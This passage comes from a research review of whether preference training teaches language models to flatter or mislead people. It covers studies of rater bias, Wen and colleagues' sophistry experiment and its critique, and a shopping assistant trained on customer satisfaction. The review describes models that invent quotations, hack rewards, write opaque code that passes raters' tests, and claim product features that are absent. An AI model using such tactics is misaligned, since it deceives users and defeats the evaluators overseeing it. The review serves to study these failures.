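Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In the worked example, a 60% win rate was enough for strong training to make misleading answers much more common. But the favoured answers in that example were all misleading, whereas agreeing with the user was often correct in these datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker when the user made an invalid moral claim than when the user made a valid factual claim, which is roughly what one would want from raters.

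Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader had judged invalid. Their preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from a margin of 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, whereas in HH-RLHF the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, preferred answers in these two datasets were only slightly more likely to show it than rejected ones, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference.

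Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people are more biased towards agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena result on invalid moral claims fits that idea, but the overall margin was larger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in users, topics and the models that wrote the answers. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won because it was better in some other way. A language model was also used to classify which moral claims were invalid, and people disagree about such classifications.

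These results make it hard to argue that raters in general want to hear that they are right. But a reward model could still learn to favour agreement itself if most users in a dataset make valid claims, because the answer that agrees with the user will then usually deserve to be preferred.

### False answers to people with mistaken beliefs

Sharma and colleagues also compared false answers with true ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained the mistake, and the other agreed with the user. To make the false answer as convincing as possible, they instructed a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

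Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They saw the prompt and the two answers, were told little more than to choose the better one, and were not allowed to look anything up. The researchers expected the crowdworkers to judge more reliably because they were not the people who held the mistaken belief.

Raters usually preferred the truthful answer, so people could often tell a good explanation from a skilful falsehood without outside help. They did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, with difficulty measured by the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each one being true.

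The test favoured the false answers, because they were selected from 4,096 candidates and the researchers did not describe doing the same for the true ones. It may also have been unfair to some raters. The researchers call the dataset a proof of concept and accept that some of the "misconceptions" may be correct. The hardest group includes disputed claims about diet, sleep and education, where a rater who preferred the agreeable answer was not necessarily fooled.

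The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 also scored these false answers. It scored the false answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers did not judge bare corrections, but at least for the reward model, a true answer had to be as informative as the false one to compete. A model can write such an answer only if it can identify why the user is wrong.

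### Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model

In their first test, the same team used this reward model to choose the best of N answers, with N up to 32, from an ordinary model that had not been told to deceive anyone. As N grew, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. On these measures, selection with a reward model that had learned partly from human choices reduced sycophancy.

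The reward model could have reduced sycophancy further. The researchers made a second version of it by starting each conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This version consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the original. The original could therefore detect sycophancy to some extent, but penalised it less when the user had not asked for the truth.

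In a further test, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from the model they had told to deceive. Selecting from more answers again reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always picking a truthful answer when there was one would have cut this to about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

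However, when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat the mistakes about poems and to praise a text because the user liked it. It already did both to some extent before this training began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that three open models had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, which increased it in four of nine comparisons.

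Sharma and colleagues could not fully isolate the influence of human raters, because Anthropic had trained the reward model on both human judgements of helpfulness and an AI system's judgements of harmlessness.

### Support in personal conflicts

Questions of personal advice often have no fact to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model takes the user's side. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that on average the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models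 affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how people respond to such support. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a single reply, which either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. They did not know what that verdict was. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

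A supportive reply made people surer that they had been right, by about 62% and 43% in the two imagined settings and 25% in the live chat. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from a person changed these effects significantly. People who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more.

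Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better. An earlier preprint with the same title covered two of the experiments. In it, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that average quality ratings were 9% higher, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, in both the imagined conflicts and the live chat. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

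This is good evidence that people like advice that supports them, and random assignment makes it stronger causal evidence than the analyses of existing choices. It is weaker evidence that they prefer falsehood. In the imagined conflicts, the favoured reply contradicted the majority view on the forum, which is a reasonable standard but not a fact. In the live chat, the researchers had only the participant's side of the story. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas preference training normally uses direct comparisons. Someone who saw both replies together might have noticed what the supportive one left out.

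### Length, polish and formatting

Raters may prefer long, well-presented answers because those answers contain more useful information. The preference would show bias if raters also rewarded presentation that adds nothing or hides a mistake.

An early study by Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers on Stack Overflow. According to Hosking and colleagues' summary, people preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time, even though 52% of its answers contained errors, partly because of its wordy, chatty style. These figures do not show how often people preferred a wrong answer to a right one. People preferred the human answer in most cases, and because 48% of ChatGPT's answers had no errors, the ones they preferred could in principle all have been correct, though that is unlikely.

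Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, isolated length more directly. People saw a model's answer to a question with an explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations expressed doubt that matched the model's own uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result supports the idea that length makes errors harder to notice, but because participants did not choose between two answers, it does not show that raters would choose the longer answer when it was wrong.

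Votes on Chatbot Arena provide evidence about choice. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in the post *Does Style Matter?*, extended the Bradley-Terry model that the site uses for its rankings by adding terms for style. For two models A and B:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *w* × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, each with its own weight *w*. Fitting these weights together with the models' strengths gives an estimate of how strong a model would look if its answers had the same style as its rival's. Length had by far the largest weight. After the correction, some small models with a polished style, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while other models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose. Without such a correction, developers can move up the ranking by submitting a variant tuned to voters'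 tastes.

This method cannot prove that style caused the votes. A long answer may be long because it covers more, and correcting for length would then discount that coverage along with any padding. The analysis also does not measure whether the answers are true.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. People chose an answer formatted as a list over one that wasn't 65.5% of the time. They chose an answer with technical jargon over one without it only 54.4% of the time. Better answers may happen to use more lists and jargon, which could explain these preferences.

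### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation should help raters by giving them something to check, but it can also make a claim look reliable to those who never open the link. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) studied this by collecting votes on pairs of models that can search the web, using a site modelled on Chatbot Arena. The dataset contains more than 24,000 paired single- and multi-turn conversations and about 12,000 votes.

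Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers also checked the cited pages against the statements they were attached to, and found that citations attracted votes even when the page did not directly support the statement. Voters apparently responded more to the presence of a source than to its content.

An unsupported statement can still be true, so these voters are not necessarily choosing falsehoods. But the citations do mislead them about the quality of the answer, since readers normally assume that a cited source supports the claim. Models can also produce citations very easily. A rater who would have to read several pages to check one answer may well accept the links without opening them.

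### What automated judges add

If a reward model or a chatbot acting as judge scores a feature more highly than people do, selection will favour that feature even though the raters never asked for it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by rewriting answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. For each of five features, people judged 100 pairs of answers. Each pair received three judgements, and the majority decided the result. The sycophancy test used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The rewritten answer flattered the user and endorsed the question's framing.

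People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, which suggests no preference, though with 100 pairs the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Three chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Part of the bias towards sycophancy may therefore enter after people have judged the answers, when a developer uses a chatbot as the judge instead.

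The four reward models that the team tested chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did. But when a rewritten answer contained unnecessary jargon, or replaced specific claims with vague ones, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with the choices of a reward model (+0.36).

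A reward model can learn to reward a trait that merely accompanies quality, even if every human verdict in its training data was sensible. For example, if experts write better answers and also use more technical terms, the model may learn to give high scores to jargon even when the expertise is missing.

The finding that people were indifferent to sycophancy seems to conflict with the higher ratings Cheng and colleagues found, but the settings were quite different. Calling someone's question insightful has little in common with telling them they were right to fall out with a friend. Judges in the first study were also reading a stranger's question, and open flattery of someone else can be grating.

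### How stable the verdicts are

All of these studies treat a verdict as a sign of what the rater prefers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would stand by their choices. The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people choose one of two photographs of faces, are secretly handed the other, and then explain why they picked the one they were given.

Fifty people recruited through Prolific read a prompt and two answers side by side and chose the better one. A new page then showed the chosen answer and asked them to explain their choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a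 planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swapped answer appeared alone, so participants had to compare it with their memory of a stranger's text on a subject they might not care about. In real annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the original choice would have gone into the dataset unchanged, so the experiment does not show that 91% of verdicts are worthless. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. The result is better evidence about written justifications, which people can apparently produce for either answer.

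How often people agree is a more direct measure of stability. The participants' choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time. If every pair of answers divided people about two to one, they would agree about 56% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been closely matched.

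Inconsistency of this sort does not by itself favour misleading answers. Suppose that a share *u* of verdicts are no better than coin flips. An answer that would otherwise win with probability *p* then wins with probability

(1 − *u*) × *p* + *u* / 2

Random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50% but never past it. If truthful answers win 70% of careful comparisons and half of all verdicts are random, truthful answers still win 60% overall. Random verdicts weaken a preference for confident nonsense in the same way.

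Wu argues that instability in real judgements is not random, because wording and layout push people in particular directions. There is also some evidence that reward models rely more on superficial cues when the labels are less informative. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which leaves no information about what people preferred. Smaller amounts of swapping were hard to detect with the standard accuracy test, since swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

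AI judges had a different weakness. When a user openly pressed them to change their minds, the typical model gave in on about 91% of trials. But when the user calmly and wrongly told them that they had chosen the other answer, 9 of 15 models almost always corrected the mistake.

### Where the preferred answer was false

Tone, length, formatting and citations all affect how people judge answers, as does support for the user, at least in personal advice. There is much less evidence that people then chose false answers.

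| Cue | Effect on raters | Was the favoured answer false? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | Fewer errors noticed, and higher marks | Often flawed, but Hosking and colleagues did not pair it with a true answer |
| Agreement with a misconception | Usually lost to a good correction | Yes, in the minority of cases where it won, apart from disputed claims (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Support in a personal conflict | Quality ratings about 9% higher | It contradicted the community's verdict in the imagined conflicts (Cheng and colleagues) |
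| Agreement in existing choices | Weak overall, strong in some groups of prompts | Sometimes, if the grader was right about which claims were invalid (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
| Length and formatting | More votes, and more confidence in the case of length | Not established |
| Citations | More votes | Sometimes unsupported, which is not the same as false |
| Added flattery | None detected | Not tested (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |

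Only the experiment on misconceptions had people choose between a true answer and a known false answer to the same prompt, and they usually chose the true one. These studies therefore do not establish that the average reward gap on factual questions favours misleading answers. They do make it plausible that the gap favours them on particular prompts, especially where the claim is hard to check and the false answer is well written. This matters because training can respond to each prompt separately, so a model can learn to mislead on those prompts even if the average gap favours true answers.

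None of the studies measured both how often raters noticed an error and which answer they preferred when they missed it. The false answers were either ordinary mistakes or written by a model told to deceive. A model trained on human approval might learn other ways to be convincing that raters have had no chance to get used to.

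## The main test with human evaluators, and the dispute over it

Unlike the studies of raters, Wen and colleagues trained models, using automatic stand-ins for human judgement, and then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Wrong answers became more convincing, while the models became no better at the tasks. The team calls this unintended sophistry. Their paper, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), is probably the most direct test of whether preference training teaches models to fool people. In December 2025, three other researchers argued that faults in the training set-up had produced much of the effect.

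### Two tasks with checkable answers

The experiment needed tasks where raters would miss errors but a computer could still grade the answers. One was QuALITY, which asks reading-comprehension questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

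The other task was APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems that the model had to solve in Python. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The team first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate about 2,100 correct programs. It then trained both models with reinforcement learning.

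For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. Khan and colleagues had collected these judgements for a 2024 study of debate, in which judges had no time limit. The general one was trained on about 38,700 comparisons by ChatbotArena users.

No large collection of human verdicts on programs existed, so the team wrote a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. The rule's verdicts correlated with human raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts did with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

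### How the raters worked

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten university students with Python experience judged the programs. The team started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who did badly or cheated in a practice round. Those dropped from the reading task included people who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than average.

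Raters on the reading task had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens in that time, so they had to skim or search. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

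Each rater reported how confident they were that the model's output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Anything above 50% counted as approval. In the reading task, a correct judgement earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In the programming task, a correct judgement earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. An incorrect judgement earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and being unsure also earned $2.

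The payment scheme rewarded confident guessing as well as accuracy. A programming rater who flipped a coin and claimed full confidence would earn $5 on average, compared with $2 for admitting doubt. The team deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and warns against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

### More approval without more correct answers

The table shows the human results. Changes are in percentage points.

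| Task and reward | Change in approval | Change in correctness | Evaluation error, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | Little or no gain | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | Little or no gain | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluation error is the share of all verdicts in which the rater accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if the model's arguments stayed the same, because a model that gets better at easy questions has harder ones left among its mistakes.

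These figures also show where the extra approval came from. Raters make two kinds of mistake, so

evaluation error = wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected

approval − correctness = wrong answers accepted − right answers rejected

with every term a share of all answers. Adding the two lines and halving the result gives

wrong answers accepted = (evaluation error + approval − correctness) / 2

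With the general reward, this share rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so almost all of the increase came from wrong answers. If correctness in programming did not change at all, almost all of the increase in approval there also came from wrong answers.

The raters were not very good at the reading task even before the model was trained. Their error rate was above 40%, and guessing would give 50%. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their error rate was 58.5%. Since the model chose the right answer about half the time, raters must have accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so using their verdicts to choose among its answers would have favoured wrong ones. This is stronger evidence of a harmful bias than a high false-positive rate alone, although raters judged answers one at a time and did not compare them.

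Error rates rose for most raters: 71% of them with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049), since only ten people took part. Raters tried no less hard after the model was trained. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

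The team tested 250 questions in each setting and based the false-positive rates on only about 100 of them. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way on each increase, so the increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

In the reading task, the models often invented evidence both before and after training. This evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training, and raters found it more convincing afterwards. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave a loose argument about subscriptions and fees. The trained model presented economic statistics as quotations from the passage, and the rater cited them as a reason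 to agree.

Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and that its arguments were more consistent. The starting model's arguments sometimes shifted from supporting one option to supporting the other, which revealed the mistake.

Wrong programs became harder to check after training. They had fewer helper functions (separate pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated control flow. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its error was in a short function where raters could find it. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set. Its nested loops were hard to follow, so the rater relied on writing tests, and the program passed all the tests the rater wrote.

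The trained model had never seen the raters' tests, but it had learned to pass the two easy tests for each training problem, and this carried over to the similar tests that people write for themselves. It also made fewer obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. That would normally be an improvement, but raters had used such mistakes to spot bad programs quickly.

The team chose these examples to illustrate the tactics, so the examples do not show how often each tactic fooled a rater. The measurements of program structure cover more cases, but they do not prove that training favoured unreadable code because it was unreadable. The reward was based only on running tests, so it did not depend on whether a person would find the code confusing.

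### Training on correctness instead

To check whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained more models that were rewarded for true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged their answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the model's choice, so training did not push the model to argue more persuasively, and raters often said they were unsure. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

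This is evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically make models more misleading. The outcome depended on the reward, and developers often have no reward like the one used here. The result also shows that the training code could improve correctness, which matters for the dispute that followed.

### A test for planted deception

The team then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a network's output from its internal activity. Anthropic researchers had built a similar probe to catch a "sleeper agent", a model that an overlapping team had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

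The original probe used a direction that might indicate bad behaviour, calculated as the difference in the model's activity between answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. On the sleeper agent, this separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with the two-test reward.

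They conclude that a detector which works on planted deception may fail on misleading behaviour that arises in training. That seems right, and it is a reason not to test safety tools only on models built to misbehave. But the probe may also have failed because there was no deception to detect. The sleeper agent had learned to switch between good and bad code, so its internal activity probably differed between the two. A model that merely writes plausible programs may have no internal state that marks the wrong ones. The probe's failure therefore does not show that the model was hiding what it knew, and nothing else in the experiment establishes deception in the strict sense.

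### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and first ran the published code. When they trained with the general reward on the reading task, they saw the same pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

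They also found that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The released starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A model with this habit mostly defends whichever answer appears under its usual letter, rather than weighing the two options.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing information. The code had cut each passage to at most its first 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to determine the right answer, and its answer was no for about 86–88% of questions. GPT-4o is not a perfect judge of this, but it was reasonably suited to the task, since it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full passages.

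A model that answered the remaining 12–14% of questions correctly and guessed the others would score about 56–57%, so there was little room for honest improvement unless the shortened passages held partial clues. The critics' claim that the model could not learn to be right is probably a little too strong, since correctness did rise in the control, which presumably used the same shortened passages.

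The reward models had even less information. Each received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the passage, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. It could base its reward only on whether the argument sounded right and on any clues in the question itself.

The critics complain that the original paper does not mention these choices. A careful reader could have noticed one of them, because a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them. But the table does not show that the code shortened the passages for the model being trained, and the main text describes the pipeline as standard.

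The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30–35% of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggested that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs that were harder to read. They did not test this, and thought it would be somewhat surprising if such problems explained most of the programming result.

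### The partial rerun

The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 could not process passages that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also told the model to reason before answering, whereas the original model had given its answer first and then defended it.

After these changes, training raised both reward and accuracy. The critics also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a set-up to see what it contributed. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model.

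| Run on the reading task, general reward | Model | Information | Accuracy | Reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | Shortened passage for the model, none for the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Chandna and colleagues, corrected | Llama 3.1, 8B | Full passage for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Chandna and colleagues, ablation | Llama 3.1, 8B | As in the original | Stayed close to chance | No |

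Chandna and colleagues give two sets of accuracy figures for the corrected set-up. Their training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%, while their figures for the model before and after reinforcement learning are 49% and 72%. They do not explain the difference, but guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 36% probably includes answers that never reached a choice. The new prompt asked for reasoning first, and early in training the model often ran out of space before it gave its answer.

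The last two rows show that access to the passage made a large difference to accuracy, which is the best-supported part of the critique. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, training can make the model much more accurate, even if the reward model learned from ordinary users' preferences.

The critics go further and attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their ablation does not support this. The information was still missing in the ablation, yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must have played a part. The critics did not test these two changes separately. They argue fairly that either explanation would make the original result fragile, but this does not show that missing information fully explains it.

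The ablation also defined reward hacking narrowly, as requiring true accuracy to fall. Unintended sophistry requires only that a model become more convincing without being right more often. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could fit that description, but testing this would have required showing its answers to people.

The corrected run also changed the reward model's instructions, which could have affected the result. The new instructions identified the quotations that matched the passage word for word, warned the reward model not to trust the others, and told it to score answers by whether they were correct. Invented quotations had been one of the original model's main tactics, and these instructions gave the reward model a defence against them. Developers could reasonably do the same, but the improvement cannot all be attributed to longer passages.

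The critics reran one of the three settings and did no human study. Each run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days, a lot for an academic budget. They did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, though they expected that reward to have the same flaw.

### The original team's reply

The original team defended this design in a reply included in the December 2025 version of the critique. They said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate real raters with little time, who cannot check a long article for every answer. They also pointed to earlier studies of the same reading task in which the judges could not see the whole passage.

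The critics answered that those judges had help that the reward models in the disputed experiment lacked. Some of the judges heard two debaters argue opposite sides, and a tool showed them which quotations were genuine.

The team defended the shortened passages on the grounds that popular training software often cuts long inputs. They accepted that the leading laboratories may be able to afford long passages, but thought many smaller companies could not. This is reasonable as a point about general practice, but the cuts here removed the information needed to answer nearly nine questions in ten, and a developer who noticed that would presumably fix it.

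The two sides also meant different things by "unintended". The original team had not told the models to deceive, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They had built flawed rewards, but they considered the deception of people unintended because the models went on to fool people, whose weaknesses differed from those of the reward models. They described the experiment as a model organism, meaning a system built to show a failure so that researchers can study it. They also accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that others could draw the line elsewhere.

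Their account of intent is convincing, but it does not settle whether the set-up was realistic. The original paper presented the behaviour as emerging from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted this with experiments that use rewards designed to be hacked. Calling the same set-up a model organism with built-in flaws is a more modest claim, and the evidence fits it better.

### What the experiment still supports

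The human results stand, since Chandna and colleagues did not dispute that raters accepted more wrong answers after training. They also reproduced the pattern in reward and accuracy found before the human study. The experiment therefore shows that training on a reward that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones can teach a model to be persuasive, at least when the model often lacks the information to be right. Lang and colleagues analysed a similar case in theory, in which the rater sees only part of what happened.

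The test also showed, as the theory could not, that tactics the reading model learned against a reward model without the passage worked on people who had the passage on their screens. These raters were short of time, as raters usually are. The tactics carried over although Wen and colleagues had argued that people are harder to fool than a proxy.

The programming result deserves more weight than it usually gets in this dispute, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on whether a program passed two tests, which is a weak but real check. However, the reward was a rule written to imitate raters, so the result is evidence about incomplete checking rather than about preference judgements themselves.

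None of this shows that well-built preference training makes models more misleading. In the only corrected run, the model gave correct answers much more often after training. That run also doesn't show that the problem goes away, because 28% of the answers were still wrong and no person judged them. If people had, they might have caught those errors more easily than before, or found them more convincing.

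Even if the errors had become more convincing, the total harm could have fallen. If wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of all answers, as in the corrected run, while the share of them that raters accepted rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original experiment, then accepted wrong answers would fall from about 24% to about 20% of all answers. Users would meet fewer convincing mistakes overall but have more trouble recognising each one.

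The experiment provides little evidence about whether the effect grows with capability, since every model in it had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The switch to Llama 3.1 coincided with the new prompts, so it isn't clear evidence that better models resist the effect. To separate the effects of model and prompts, a team would need to train models of several sizes with full passages, then collect timed human judgements of their answers from before and after training, which neither team did.

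## Other training experiments and deployed products

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment could at least search the passage or run the program. People who ask a chatbot what to buy, or how to handle a personal problem, often can't check the answer until later. Several teams have trained models on approval in settings like these, mostly with other language models playing the customers or users. Meta and OpenAI have also trained models on the reactions of real users.

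### A shopping assistant trained on satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants before and after preference training. A customer has to choose between three products, such as televisions, and can see only their prices. The assistant also has a list of each product's features, sometimes with gaps. The customer asks the assistant for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen.

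For each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the researchers took the cheapest product and wrote three versions of its entry, in which the feature was present, absent or not specified. A language model then classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Llama 3 (8B), before | Llama 3 (8B), after | Llama 2 (7B), before | Llama 2 (7B), after |
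|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

These effects are very large. Training multiplied by about 16 the odds that Llama 3 would claim a feature was present when it was absent. That is twice the increase in the worked example where β = 5 and the misleading answer wins 60% of comparisons.

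Liang, Hu and colleagues trained these models for *RLHS* (2025) using approval from a larger model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) rather than from people. The larger model played the customer, comparing pairs of conversations and choosing the more satisfying one, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training. It chose before finding out whether the product met the customer's needs, so it had almost no way to notice a false claim. In the terms of the worked example, *q* was close to zero, and good news about the cheapest product is more attractive than bad news. The experiment confirms that training can go badly wrong when raters cannot check anything, but it does not show how often real raters are in that position.

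Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether the models still represented the truth. They asked each model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of its answer as an estimate of its belief. Their "bullshit index" is

index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and claim|

The measure is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly (or always contradict them) and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Because the estimated beliefs held up better than the claims, Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the models less likely to report the truth, rather than less able to track it.

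An assistant is unlikely to claim a feature out of ignorance when its own information shows that the feature is absent. But the index would also rise if a model had simply learned to say yes, and Llama 3's positive claims rose from 40% of replies to 83%, averaged over the three versions. A habit of saying yes misleads customers, but it is not by itself deception in the strict sense. Shkolnikov's objection to inferring a belief from a separate question also applies here.

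The training also made other kinds of misleading language more common. In the shop, paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The increases were much smaller outside the shop, at 8–10% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and 4–10% on political questions. These figures rely on classifications by another language model, which matched the majority view of human judges 70–90% of the time, although the judges often disagreed with one another.

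A test with real people gave a less clear result. In *RLHS*, 100 people recruited through Prolific used a Llama 3 model trained on immediate satisfaction. They rated the service 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, but only 2.65 once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64%, so the model had misled many of them. However, a separate group of 100 people gave an almost identical first rating, 3.69, to a more truthful model trained on feedback that took the outcome into account. Real people were therefore about equally satisfied without the rosy claims that simulated customers had rewarded. Each person used only one of the models, so a direct comparison might have shown a stronger preference.

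### Targeting susceptible users

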